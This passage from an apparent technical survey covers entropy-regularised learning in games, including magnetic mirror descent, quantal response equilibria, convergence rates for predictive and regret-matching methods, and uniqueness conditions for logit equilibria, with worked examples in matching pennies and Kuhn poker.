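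In the earlier game with payoffs A = [[3, −1], [−1, 1]], setting τ = 1 and η = 1/9 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If both players start at 50–50, the first row is worth 1 more to Player 1 than the second, so Player 1's log-odds rise from 0 to 0.1 and the probability of the first row rises to 0.525. This moves it away from the QRE probability of 0.466. It reaches 0.567 after five steps, then falls once Player 2 has moved far enough away from the first column. The players' strategies still circle the QRE, but they get closer to it each time around.

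In a tree, the update reduces to the soft-value recursion with different inputs:

Q(I, a) = η r_t(I, a) + log p_{t,I}(a) + Σ_J V(J),

V(I) = (1 + ητ) log Σ_a exp(Q(I, a)/(1 + ητ)),

p_{t+1,I}(a) = exp((Q(I, a) − V(I))/(1 + ητ)).

A round therefore costs about the same as one of ordinary mirror descent.

The "magnet" is the strategy the players would move towards if payoffs did not matter. In a table with entropy rewards it is uniform play, and in a tree with dilated entropy it is the strategy that makes all reduced plans equally likely. The algorithm also works with any other fixed magnet that gives every move positive probability, and the players then converge to the equilibrium of a game that penalises distance from that magnet. Moving the magnet or lowering the temperature over time can lead to a Nash equilibrium instead.

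### Why the error shrinks, and what limits the step

Let E_t = K(x*, x_t) + K(y*, y_t) be the divergence of the current strategies from the QRE (x*, y*). For a table, the theorem is that if η ≤ τ/L², then

E_{t+1} ≤ E_t/(1 + ητ).

The constant L is the largest absolute value in the payoff matrix. It limits how much a change in one player's strategy can change the other's payoffs.

The proof compares the entropy's pull with the error from responding to an outdated strategy. Player 1 responds to y_t, but by then Player 2 has moved to y_{t+1}. The resulting error is at most η²L² times the divergence between the new strategies and the QRE, plus a term that the penalty for moving cancels. The pull contributes ητ times the same divergence. The step-size condition, η²L² ≤ ητ, ensures that the pull offsets the error, and what remains of the pull gives the factor 1/(1 + ητ). The infinite slope of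 entropy at zero probability isn't a problem, because the algorithm solves for the entropy term exactly and takes gradients only of the payoffs.

With L = 1, the largest allowed step size is η = τ, and each step divides the error by 1 + τ². Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes about 1,390 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 138,000 at τ = 0.01, so a temperature ten times lower requires about a hundred times as many steps.

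A better proof could not remove this dependence, because matching pennies attains it. Close to the equilibrium, the update is approximately

x′ = (x + ηy)/(1 + ητ),  y′ = (y − ηx)/(1 + ητ),

which multiplies the squared distance by (1 + η²)/(1 + ητ)². This factor is smallest at η = τ, where it equals 1/(1 + τ²), the rate in the theorem.

The step counts apply to tables. In the sequence form, the allowed step also depends on the curvature of dilated entropy, which Sokota and colleagues know to be positive but do not calculate. They also prove that the regularised gap eventually shrinks at a linear rate, but with half the exponent, so t steps reduce it by a factor of (1 + ητ)^(t/2).

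### Predicting the opponent's next move

A player who could respond to the opponent's next strategy instead of the current one would avoid the error from outdated information. Cen and colleagues begin with this impossible algorithm. Player 1's update would be

x_{t+1,i} ∝ x_{t,i}^(1−ητ) exp(η(Ay_{t+1})_i),

with the matching rule for Player 2. It would shrink the divergence by a factor of 1 − ητ per step for any η up to 1/τ, and at η = 1/τ it would reach the QRE in one step. But computing it means solving for both new strategies at once, which is as hard as the original problem.

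Their two practical algorithms replace y_{t+1} with a prediction. In the predictive update, an extragradient method, both players first take a trial step against each other's current strategies. They then return to their starting strategies and take the real step against each other's trial strategies. This requires two payoff calculations per round. The optimistic method takes the trial step using the payoffs from the previous round's trial strategies, which the players already have, so it needs only one new calculation.

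In matching pennies without entropy, the predictive update gives

x′ = (1 − η²)x + ηy,  y′ = (1 − η²)y − ηx.

The prediction adds an inward pull, and the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. This pull is negligible if the steps are too small. *A Unified Variational Design of Predictive Mirror Descent in Convex Games* (2026) shows that the stabilising correction is proportional to the step size, so predictive methods follow the same path as ordinary mirror descent when steps become infinitely small.

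The step size no longer has to shrink with the temperature, because prediction controls the outward push. The table gives the number of steps needed under each theorem to cut the divergence from the QRE by a factor of a million in a table game with L = 1.

| Method | Largest step for τ ≤ 1 | Payoff calculations per step | Steps at τ = 0.1 | Steps at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | τ | 1 | 1,390 | 138,000 |
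| Predictive update | 1/(τ + 2) | 2 | 283 | 2,770 |
| Optimistic method | 1/4 | 1 | 546 | 5,520 |

Both predictive methods need about ten times as many steps when the temperature falls by a factor of ten, instead of a hundred times as many. The two require almost the same amount of computation when the extra payoff calculations are included. The size of the game hardly affects the number of steps for any of the three methods, because players who start with uniform strategies over m and n options have a divergence of at most log m + log n, which is 9.2 for 100 options each.

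These guarantees are for the worst case, and the one direct comparison gave the opposite result. Sokota and colleagues ran all three methods on four payoff tables from a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, the largest with 50 options per player. Each method used the largest step its theorem allows, and magnetic mirror descent was the fastest. However, their description counts two payoff calculations per step for the optimistic method, while Cen and colleagues' version needs only one, so the comparison may have made the method look slower than it is. All three methods also converged faster with steps larger than the theorems allow, so these limits are a poor guide to the best settings in practice.

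Cen and colleagues extend their method to the kind of Markov game that Savas and colleagues studied, in which both players see the current state. Each state has its own payoff table, and the algorithm alternates between solving these tables approximately and updating the values of the states. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) continues this work in the same setting. Neither proof covers trees with hidden information, where a player cannot tell which payoff table applies. The closest result for such trees is the linear rate that Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 for an optimistic method with dilated entropy.

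### Tests on four small games

Sokota and colleagues also tested magnetic mirror descent on four games with hidden information. Two were Kuhn poker and a six-card version of Leduc poker (Farina and colleagues used ten cards). The third was Abrupt Dark Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board without seeing the other's stones, and loses a turn by choosing an occupied cell. The fourth was Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in private and make bids about the results.

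| Game | Positions, not counting chance | Test of convergence to the reduced-normal-form QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 | Divergence from Gambit's solution |
| 2×2 Abrupt Dark Hex | 471 | Divergence from Gambit's solution |
| Liar's Dice with four-sided dice | 8,176 | Regularised gap |
| Leduc poker | 9,300 | Regularised gap |

Sokota and colleagues say the counts exclude endings, but the count of 54 for Kuhn poker must include them, since the game has 24 positions where a player moves and 30 endings.

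For the two smaller games, the researchers measured the error against the QRE computed by Gambit, a free game theory program. Gambit had difficulty computing the QRE of the other two, so for those they tracked the regularised gap, which can be calculated without knowing the solution. The error shrank at a linear rate in all four games, and faster at higher temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The players received exact expected payoffs in every round, which is feasible only in games of about this size.

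### Separate updates at each information set

The proof requires sequence-form strategies, but most reinforcement-learning programs store the probabilities of moves at each information set and estimate the payoff that follows each move. Sokota and colleagues therefore tried the table update locally:

p_{t+1,I}(a) ∝ [p_{t,I}(a) exp(η u_t(I, a))]^(1/(1+ητ)),

where u_t(I, a) is the payoff u(I, a) from the AQRE rule, calculated for the current strategies. If these probabilities stop changing, they form an AQRE.

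With η = τ/10, the players' strategies approached Gambit's AQRE in all four small games and at every temperature tested. The error sometimes rose for a while, but over long periods it fell at a roughly linear rate. Sokota and colleagues had no proof of convergence, so the strategies might still cycle in other games. The strong-monotonicity argument fails here, as the uniqueness proof does, because the players' payoff terms no longer cancel.

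Sokota and colleagues saw the same pattern of convergence when the values also included later entropy, which made the target the equilibrium that rewards entropy only at visited positions. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar have proved convergence to this kind of equilibrium, although for a different algorithm and in a weaker sense. They weight the entropy at each information set by the probability that all players' moves and chance lead there, which gives exactly the expected entropy at visited positions. They also force the players to explore by giving every move a minimum probability, so their theorem concerns the equilibrium of that constrained game, not the AQRE.

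Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar's algorithm learns from one sampled play per round and updates only the information sets along its path. Earlier methods that learn this way usually estimate counterfactual values by dividing the payoff by the probability of the player's own moves on the way to the decision. If the player reaches a decision once in a thousand plays, the estimates produced there are a thousand times too large. The algorithm avoids this by using values that already include the probability of the whole path. Its step sizes also increase with depth in the tree, so that later decisions can adapt while earlier ones barely change.

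They prove that the divergences from equilibrium over T rounds add up to at most about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. At least one of the T strategy pairs must therefore have a divergence of order 1/√T or less. This guarantee is called best-iterate convergence. It doesn't ensure that the last pair is close to equilibrium, so a program has to keep checking the gap to equilibrium to find the best pair. The result holds with high probability when the players learn from sampled plays, and with certainty when they see exact payoffs.

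Sampling single plays makes such methods usable in very large games. Another way to avoid dividing by small probabilities is to explore all of one player's options in each round. In Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of about 10⁵³⁵ positions, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar calculate that this would mean visiting more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets per round, compared with at most 4,000 in a single play. Their experiments used the same four small games as above, and their algorithm reached lower exploitability than a sampled version of magnetic mirror descent in all four, even though they used the same step size at every information set, which the theorem does not allow.

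*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports that convergence guarantees for regularised policy-gradient methods now extend to strategies stored as move probabilities. These guarantees are for reaching a Nash equilibrium by moving the magnet or lowering the temperature, and do not establish that the local update above converges to the AQRE at a fixed temperature.

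### Learning from sampled payoffs

If the players of a table game learn only the payoff r of the move they chose, each can still estimate the payoffs of all moves without bias. The player records r/p(a) for the chosen move a, where p(a) is the probability of choosing it, and zero for the others. These estimates are noisy. For example, a move with probability 0.01 that earns 1 produces an estimate of 100. Sokota and colleagues tried this in the Diplomacy tables with step sizes that shrank in proportion to 1/√t. Magnetic mirror descent and both of Cen and colleagues' methods still approached the QRE, though no theorem guaranteed it. Using a running average of each move's past payoffs reduced the noise and appeared to speed up convergence.

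Later work proves guarantees for games with KL regularisation, which replaces the entropy reward with a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference strategy. In a matrix game, a uniform reference strategy gives the QRE. Anupam Nayak and colleagues obtained logarithmic regret for KL-regularised Markov games in 2025. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) achieves regret that grows like a power of log T in matrix games without regularisation, but it measures regret against the value of the game, which is an easier target than the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

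Other researchers ask how much can be learned from a fixed set of past games. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study one-shot games in which both players see a context before they choose. In one application, the context is a prompt to a language model, the players' moves are two candidate responses, and the payoff is a human's preference between them. Their method fits a payoff function to n past games by least squares and then solves the regularised game for the fitted payoffs. The regularised gap is at most of order

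(1/τ + 1/τ³) × C/n,

where C measures how well the data cover the relevant moves. Earlier guarantees were of order 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data used to cut the bound by a factor of 10 and now cuts it by a factor of 100.

The improvement comes from strong monotonicity, which keeps the estimated equilibrium within 2ε/τ of the true one if the estimated payoffs are wrong by at most ε. The regularised gap near an equilibrium grows with the square of the distance, so it is of order ε². Since ε is typically of order 1/√n, the gap is of order 1/n. Only errors in the payoffs against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy count towards ε, because the other errors cancel between the players. The data therefore must cover the equilibrium and each player's deviations from it, but not every combination of moves. The improvement fades at low temperatures, because the factor 1/τ + 1/τ³ rises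 from 2 at τ = 1 to 1,010 at τ = 0.1.

In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the 1/n rate to games with several stages. Working backwards from the last stage, they estimate the payoffs from the data, solve the regularised game at each state and pass its value back to the stage before. Solving every game exactly can take too long, so they also analyse a version that runs T rounds of mirror descent at each stage. The players' strategies after the last round keep the 1/n rate, with an additional error of order 1/√T.

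These results do not cover game trees with hidden information. The backward calculation works because both players see the state, so the game from that state onwards can be solved on its own. In Kuhn poker, the value of calling with the Queen depends on how often the opponent would have raised earlier with the Jack or the King. One could apply the theorem of Zhang and colleagues by treating each complete plan as a move in a one-shot game, but the data would then have to record those plans, and a hand of poker shows only what the players did with the cards they were dealt.

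## What does it cost to reach a Nash equilibrium by shrinking the entropy term?

Shrinking the entropy term requires more computation. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a reduced-normal-form QRE is at most a constant times the temperature τ, so a low enough τ gives any desired accuracy. But each time τ falls by a factor of 10, the step counts in the previous section's guarantees grow by a factor of 10 or 100. An algorithm can limit the extra computation by lowering τ in stages, or by keeping τ fixed and penalising distance from a reference strategy that it updates as it learns. Some newer algorithms approach a Nash equilibrium without adding entropy to the payoffs.

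### How exploitable a QRE can be

Suppose the players have N₁ and N₂ reduced plans. Player 1's dilated entropy then lies between 0 and log N₁, and Player 2's between 0 and log N₂. At a QRE (x, y), Player 1's strategy x maximises payoff plus τ times entropy, so for any other strategy x′

x′ᵀAy − xᵀAy ≤ τD₁(x) − τD₁(x′) ≤ τ log N₁.

Player 1 can therefore gain at most τ log N₁ by deviating in the original game. Player 2 can gain at most τ log N₂, and adding the two gives

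exploitability ≤ τ(log N₁ + log N₂).

In Kuhn poker, Player 1's 27 plans contribute log 27, or about 3.3, to the bound on exploitability, and Player 2's 64 plans contribute log 64, or about 4.2. The bound guarantees an exploitability below one cent only if τ is below about 0.0013.

The exploitability can be much smaller than this bound. In the earlier game with payoffs [[3, −1], [−1, 1]], the bound is 1.39τ, but the exploitability at low temperatures is about 0.46τ. In the Nash equilibrium, both players play their first option a third of the time. A logit player does this only if that option's expected payoff is τ log 2 lower than the other's, so each player loses (1/3)τ log 2 on average, and the two losses add up to about 0.46τ. The error is therefore proportional to τ whenever the Nash equilibrium requires an uneven mixture. In matching pennies the mixture is even, and the QRE is the Nash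 equilibrium at every temperature.

The bound grows with the number of information sets. With 13 cards instead of three, it rises from 7.5τ to about 32τ, because dilated entropy adds a full term for every card while each deal becomes less likely. In an AQRE, by contrast, a logit player loses at most τ log *n* at a decision with *n* moves, and a player who deviates can recover this loss only at decisions that arise in play. Player 1 faces at most two decisions per hand and Player 2 faces one, so the exploitability of an AQRE is at most 3τ log 2, or about 2.1τ, for any number of cards.

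An algorithm usually stops before it reaches the exact QRE. For any pair of strategies, the same argument gives

exploitability ≤ regularised gap + τ(log N₁ + log N₂).

More steps reduce the first term, and only a lower temperature reduces the bound's second term.

### The price of a low temperature

In a table game with 100 options per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, keeping the second term below 0.01 requires a τ of about 0.0011. Under the theorems in the previous section, cutting the divergence from the QRE at that τ by a factor of a million takes about 25,000 steps of the predictive update, or 12 million steps of magnetic mirror descent.

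In general, reaching an exploitability of ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps with prediction and 1/ε² without it, ignoring logarithmic factors. Methods without entropy can match both rates if the players use their average strategies. Ordinary regret minimisation needs about 1/ε² rounds, and Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* that methods needing about 1/ε have existed since the early 2000s. In these guarantees, the entropy term makes the current strategies converge but doesn't improve the rate.

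### Lowering the temperature in stages

Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that a simple schedule works in game trees. It uses regularised optimistic mirror descent:

1. Start with a moderate τ and uniform play at every information set.
2. Run the algorithm until the regularised gap is about as small as τ.
3. Halve τ and repeat.

Within a stage, each step multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by 1 − ητ. The step size η can be constant but must be at most 1/(8P), where P is the total number of move sequences for both players. Kuhn poker has 24 non-empty sequences, so η is at most 1/192. With that step size and τ = 0.1, reducing the divergence by a factor of a million takes about 26,500 steps.

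A stage at temperature τ needs on the order of 1/τ steps, and each stage needs about twice as many as the one before. All the earlier stages combined take no more steps than the last one. After T steps, the current strategies have an exploitability of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors.

The strategies' distance from the nearest Nash equilibrium shrinks at the same rate as their exploitability. The proof uses the fact that exploitability is at least c times this distance, where c is a positive number that depends on the payoffs. If c is small, strategies can be nearly unexploitable while still far from any equilibrium. With regularisation, the Nash equilibrium need not be unique. Earlier convergence rates for mirror descent with dilated entropy required uniqueness, which rules out Kuhn poker.

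Liu and colleagues allow unequal weights in the dilated entropy, so the solution at a fixed τ is not always the reduced-normal-form QRE. This doesn't matter here because the weights' effect disappears as τ goes to zero. In practice, Liu and colleagues start each stage from the previous stage's current strategies, and halve τ whenever the regularised gap falls to a quarter of its value at the start of the stage. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, the current strategies did much better with regularisation than without it.

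They also analysed the current strategies of Reg-CFR, their version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) that uses a quadratic term instead of entropy. If the weight on this term is proportional to the target accuracy, the best of the first T strategy pairs has an exploitability of order T^(−1/4), so reducing exploitability by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If every move must have some minimum probability, the current strategies converge to the equilibrium of that constrained game, but the theorem gives no rate. No version of CFR had either guarantee before.

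### Moving the reference strategy

The other remedy replaces the entropy reward with a penalty for moving away from reference strategies x̂ and ŷ:

max_x min_y xᵀAy − τK(x, x̂) + τK(y, ŷ),

where K is the weighted divergence from earlier sections. The references are the magnets of magnetic mirror descent. If they are a Nash equilibrium, the solution is that same equilibrium at any temperature, since neither player can raise their payoff or lower their penalty by leaving it. This suggests solving the game, making the solution the new reference, and repeating.

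Each repetition brings the reference closer to every Nash equilibrium. To see this for a table game, let (x, y) be the current reference, (x′, y′) the solution and (x*, y*) a Nash equilibrium. Player 1's best response satisfies τ(log x′ − log x) = Ay′ plus a constant. Multiply this by x* − x′, do the same for Player 2, and add the results:

τ(x* − x′)ᵀ(log x′ − log x) + τ(y* − y′)ᵀ(log y′ − log y) = x*ᵀAy′ − x′ᵀAy*.

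The right-hand side is never negative, because x* guarantees Player 1 at least the value of the game and y* holds Player 1 to at most that value. Writing the left-hand side in terms of divergences gives

K(x*, x′) + K(y*, y′) ≤ K(x*, x) + K(y*, y) − K(x′, x) − K(y′, y).

The divergence from the Nash equilibrium falls by at least as much as the reference moves.

With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the game with payoffs [[3, −1], [−1, 1]] has the QRE (0.466, 0.311), whose exploitability is 0.31. Using each solution as the reference for the next lowers the exploitability to 0.21 at the second solution, (0.369, 0.267), and to 0.10 at the fifth, (0.320, 0.345). By the tenth, it is below 0.01. If the reference stayed uniform, τ would have to be about 0.02 to do as well.

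Near the equilibrium of this game, each repetition multiplies the distance to it by 0.6. At τ = 0.1 the factor would be 0.075, and at τ = 10 it would be 0.99. A high temperature makes each regularised game easy to solve but means solving more of them.

Julien Perolat and colleagues developed this idea as "reward transformation" in 2021. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* that it works because the distance between the regularised solution and the Nash equilibrium is proportional to the penalty's weight times the reference's distance from that equilibrium. They use squared Euclidean distance instead of K, and combine it with forced mistakes to find refined equilibria.

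The weight and the timing of the moves are hard to choose by hand. According to *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2025), poor settings can make the strategies converge slowly, oscillate or get stuck. Their method adjusts the reference and the weight during learning, and discounts old regrets. They prove a best-iterate rate of 1/√T for regret matching with reward transformation. In game trees, they prove that the current strategies converge, but give no rate. Their abstract also mentions linear convergence, but their list of contributions includes no linear rate to a Nash equilibrium.

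Sokota and colleagues tested both remedies in 2022 on their four small games, using magnetic mirror descent's local update, which has no convergence proof. One version lowered the temperature and step size over time, and the other kept both constant and let the magnet trail behind the current strategy. Both versions did about as well as CFR or better, using only their current strategies, but CFR+ was the strongest method overall. Sokota and colleagues also report that magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in Leduc poker in fewer than 1,000 rounds, whereas the 2021 method of Perolat and colleagues needed 200,000.

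### Regret matching without an entropy term

CFR+ and its relatives have no temperature or step size to set, and multiplying all payoffs by ten does not change their strategies. Adding an entropy term removes this scale invariance, because τ = 0.1 has a different effect when payoffs are in cents than when they are in dollars. But until recently, scale-invariant regret-matching methods had no guarantee for their current strategies.

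Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm provided one. In regret matching, the same new payoff changes the probabilities less when the regret totals are large, so the length of the vector of totals acts like the inverse of a step size. Predictive regret matching+, a fast variant, adds a forecast of the next payoffs to the totals. This can shorten the vector, which makes the steps larger and the play unstable.

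After adding the forecast, their algorithm subtracts the same number from every total so that the vector of totals keeps its length. For example, if two moves have totals of 4 and 3, the vector has length 5. If the forecast adds 2 to the second move, the totals become 4 and 5. Subtracting 1 from each gives 3 and 4, which restores the length to 5. The real payoffs can then never shorten the vector, so the steps never grow.

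In table games, the average strategies have exploitability of order 1/T, and the best strategy pair so far has exploitability of order 1/√T. The same rates hold in a tree if the game has a "full-reach" Nash equilibrium, in which each player's own moves reach all of their information sets with positive probability. Kuhn poker has one, because Player 1 has an equilibrium strategy that sometimes checks with every card, and Player 2 moves at most once. The constants can be large if the equilibrium rarely reaches some decision, and games without a full-reach equilibrium have no such guarantee yet.

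In experiments on a table game and five game trees, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, the current strategies appeared to converge at a linear rate. The current strategies of an adaptive form of optimistic gradient descent also appeared to do so, but no algorithm was best in every game. Zhang and colleagues had no explanation for the linear rate.

*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves that in matrix games the vector of regret totals stops growing at a finite length, so the step size settles by itself. The current strategies then converge to a single Nash equilibrium, even if the game has several. If the equilibrium is unique, the set of moves in use eventually stops changing, and the algorithm behaves like a predictive method with a constant step. The linear rate follows if the final step size times the largest singular value of the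 relevant part of the payoff matrix is below 1. This is similar to the earlier condition for matching pennies, where the predictive update pulled the players inwards for any step size below 1.

Of 216 random games, Li and Huang could measure the limit precisely in 184, all of which met the condition. The predicted rate closely matched the observed one. The theorem is local, so it gives no estimate of how long the players take to get near the equilibrium. It also does not cover game trees, where the linear rate has been observed but not proved.

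### Taking turns

Mirror descent can also do without entropy in the payoffs if the players update in turn. In the earlier gradient calculation for matching pennies, simultaneous updates made the players spiral outwards. If Player 2 responds to Player 1's new strategy, the updates become

x′ = x + ηy,  y′ = y − ηx′,

and the quantity x² + y² + ηxy never changes. The players go around the equilibrium without moving away from it or settling down, so their average is a good strategy but their current strategies are not.

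Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, prove a general version of this stability. Over T rounds, the players' total regret is of order log T, so their average strategies have an exploitability of order (log T)/T. Earlier bounds on the total regret were of order T^(1/3) and then T^(1/5). The step size must be of order 1/log T, so the players need to know T in advance. The theorem allows any measure of distance that meets a smoothness condition, which Nan and Kroer verify for ordinary entropy in table games. Since mirror descent with dilated entropy is the same as multiplicative weights over reduced plans, the result carries over to trees, but the constants could be very large.

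The table compares the guarantees for reaching a Nash equilibrium when players see exact payoffs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Extra term in the payoffs? | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised optimistic mirror descent | Yes, lowered in stages | Current strategies: 1/T | Any tree; small constant step |
| Reg-CFR | Yes, small and quadratic | Best strategies so far: T^(−1/4) | Any tree; weight set by the accuracy wanted |
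| Adaptive reward transformation | Yes, with a moving reference | Current strategies converge, no rate | Any tree |
| Scale-invariant regret matching | No | Average: 1/T; best so far: 1/√T | Table, or tree with a full-reach equilibrium |
| Scale-invariant regret matching | No | Current strategies: linear once close | Table with a unique equilibrium; step-size condition |
| Alternating mirror descent | No, entropy only measures steps | Average: 1/T | Number of rounds known in advance |

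A program that can store an average strategy and calculate exact payoffs has little need for an entropy term to find a Nash equilibrium. The term is more useful when only the current strategy is available, because the 1/T guarantee for current strategies in general trees still depends on it.

### When players see only their own payoffs

Exact payoffs are a strong assumption. Under bandit feedback, each player learns only the payoff of the move they made. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the players also cannot communicate or see each other's moves, no algorithm can guarantee that the exploitability of their current strategies falls faster than T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Average strategies can achieve T^(−1/2). At these rates, reducing exploitability tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds for current strategies, compared with 100 times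 as many for average strategies.

The reason is that an opponent who plays well gives a learner little information. In one example, Player 2's equilibrium strategy is 50–50, and against it both of Player 1's moves have the same payoff. Player 1's own equilibrium strategy depends on an unknown payoff difference of size ε. If Player 2 deviates from 50–50 by δ, each round provides information of order δ²ε², so Player 1 can learn the strategy in T rounds only if δ²ε²T is at least about 1. But if Player 2's current strategy must also be accurate to within ε, δ can be no larger than about ε. This gives ε⁴T ≈ 1, or ε ≈ T^(−1/4).

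Fiegel and colleagues give two algorithms that achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors, improving on the previous rate of T^(−1/8). One alternates between exploring and playing its best estimate, which it obtains by averaging. The other avoids averaging by adding a strong regularisation term, but that term's weight can only be set if T is known in advance. If players could see each other's moves, they could estimate the whole payoff table and reach T^(−1/2).

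### Large games and neural networks

In large games, a neural network represents the strategy and learns from sampled plays, so none of the guarantees in the table applies directly. Sokota and colleagues tested magnetic mirror descent with neural networks on 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. They implemented it as a small change to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared it with unmodified PPO and with neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average strategy.

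The games were too large for Sokota and colleagues to compute exploitability easily, so they trained a separate opponent against each finished program for 10 million steps. Magnetic mirror descent lost the least to these opponents and beat the other programs head to head. PPO's approximate exploitability did not reliably fall with more training. But a trained opponent can miss weaknesses, so the true exploitability may be higher. Sokota and colleagues also tuned the temperature and step-size schedules of their own method but used default settings for the others.

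Ota and colleagues combine an entropy reward with a penalty β on policy changes in KLENT, the board-game algorithm whose fixed point is an AQRE. For table games they prove linear convergence near the equilibrium if

τ(τ + 2β) > ‖R‖²/4,

where ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. In matching pennies ‖R‖ = 2, so with β = 1 the temperature must exceed 0.41. In their simulations the players converged at τ = 0.5 and oscillated at τ = 0.3. At low temperatures β has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/τ, so a program that lowers the temperature must also take smaller steps.

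KLENT learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods on Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello, without searching ahead during training. These are games of perfect information, where an optimal player never needs to randomise. The results therefore support the idea that entropy aids exploration and stable learning, but they do not test whether it helps find the mixed strategies that games like poker require.

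Stratego requires players to hide information. DeepNash, a program by Perolat and colleagues, combined reward transformation with deep learning to play it, as Ren and colleagues note in their work on refined equilibria. The game tree is too large to calculate a Stratego program's exploitability exactly, so evidence of its strength has to come from its results against opponents.

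## What changes with more than two players or payoffs that do not sum to zero?

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) still exists, and an entropy reward still turns each player's best response into a logit response. But a QRE is no longer the solution of a single min-max problem, and a game can have several QREs at the same temperature. There is also no general guarantee that learning algorithms will reach one.

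Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a QRE exists but does not show how to find one. The theorem applies because replacing each player's strategy with the logit response to the others' strategies is a continuous map. At least one set of strategies is therefore left unchanged by the map, and any such set is a QRE.

### Where the uniqueness proof breaks

Let Player 1's payoff be xᵀAy and Player 2's be xᵀBy. Comparing two QREs (x, y) and (x′, y′) as in the zero-sum proof gives

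τ(x − x′)ᵀ(log x − log x′) + τ(y − y′)ᵀ(log y − log y′) = (x − x′)ᵀ(A + B)(y − y′).

In a zero-sum game, A + B = 0, which rules out a second QRE. In other games, the right-hand side can be positive and balance the entropy terms, so a second QRE is possible.

Some games with more than two players avoid this problem. Suppose each player plays a separate zero-sum game against each neighbour, using the same mixed strategy in all of them. The payoff terms still cancel pair by pair, so there is one QRE at every τ > 0. But it isn't enough for three players' payoffs to sum to zero, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices to make and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two.

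### A coordination game

Two players each choose one of two actions. Both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If p and q are their probabilities of choosing the first action, a QRE satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = (2q − 1)/τ,  log(q/(1 − q)) = (2p − 1)/τ.

Each player's probability rises with the other's, so p and q must be equal at a QRE. Writing m = 2p − 1 reduces the two equations to

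m = tanh(m/(2τ)).

The equation always has the solution m = 0, where both players choose at random. The curve tanh(m/(2τ)) has slope 1/(2τ) at zero and flattens on both sides. If τ is at least 1/2, the curve meets the line m only at zero. If τ is below 1/2, the curve is steeper than the line at zero and crosses it twice more.

At τ = 0.25, the game has three QREs, in which both players choose the first action with probability 0.021, 0.5 or 0.979. They match about 96% of the time in the two outer QREs and half of the time in the middle one. Repeated logit responses move away from the middle QRE, because a small deviation from 50–50 doubles with each response. The players end up at one of the outer QREs, depending on their starting strategies. As τ goes to zero, the three QREs approach the game's three Nash equilibria, in which both players always choose the second action, mix 50–50, or always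 choose the first action.

### How much entropy guarantees a single equilibrium

At a high temperature, players react weakly to changes in payoffs, so the effect of a change in one player's strategy shrinks as it passes from player to player. In the coordination game, raising q by δ raises the first action's advantage by 2δ. The slope of the logit response is p(1 − p)/τ, which is at most 1/(4τ), so p rises by at most δ/(2τ). If τ is above 1/2, each response shrinks the distance between any two sets of strategies by at least a constant factor. The response map is then a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, which repeated responses approach at a linear rate from any start.

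Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, generalises this calculation to games where each player's payoffs are linear in the others' strategies. This includes all two-player games, and games with more players if the payoffs are sums over pairs. Let ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which A can turn a change in the opponent's strategy into a change in payoffs, ignoring any amount that raises all of a player's options equally. Both changes are measured by ordinary Euclidean length. A change of length d in the payoffs changes the logit response by at most d/(2τ), and a player who is split evenly between two options attains this limit. A two-player game therefore has a single QRE if

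τ > max(‖A‖, ‖B‖)/2.

Earlier proofs used a limit of d/τ, so they required a temperature at least twice as high. In the coordination game ‖A‖ = ‖B‖ = 1, so the new condition is τ > 1/2, and the other two QREs disappear at exactly τ = 1/2.

The condition is sufficient but often not necessary, because it looks only at the size of the players' reactions and not at their direction. In matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, it requires τ > 1, although a zero-sum game has one QRE at every positive temperature. The equation that compares two QREs gives a condition that allows for this. Wang shows that the curvature of entropy is at least 2 in every direction that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The left-hand side of the equation is therefore at least 2τ times the sum of the squared distances between the players' strategies, and the game has a single QRE if

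τ > ‖A + B‖/4.

| Condition for a single QRE | Coordination game | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier contraction proofs | τ > 1 | τ > 2 |
| Wang's contraction proof | τ > 0.5 | τ > 1 |
| Condition on A + B | τ > 0.5 | τ > 0 |

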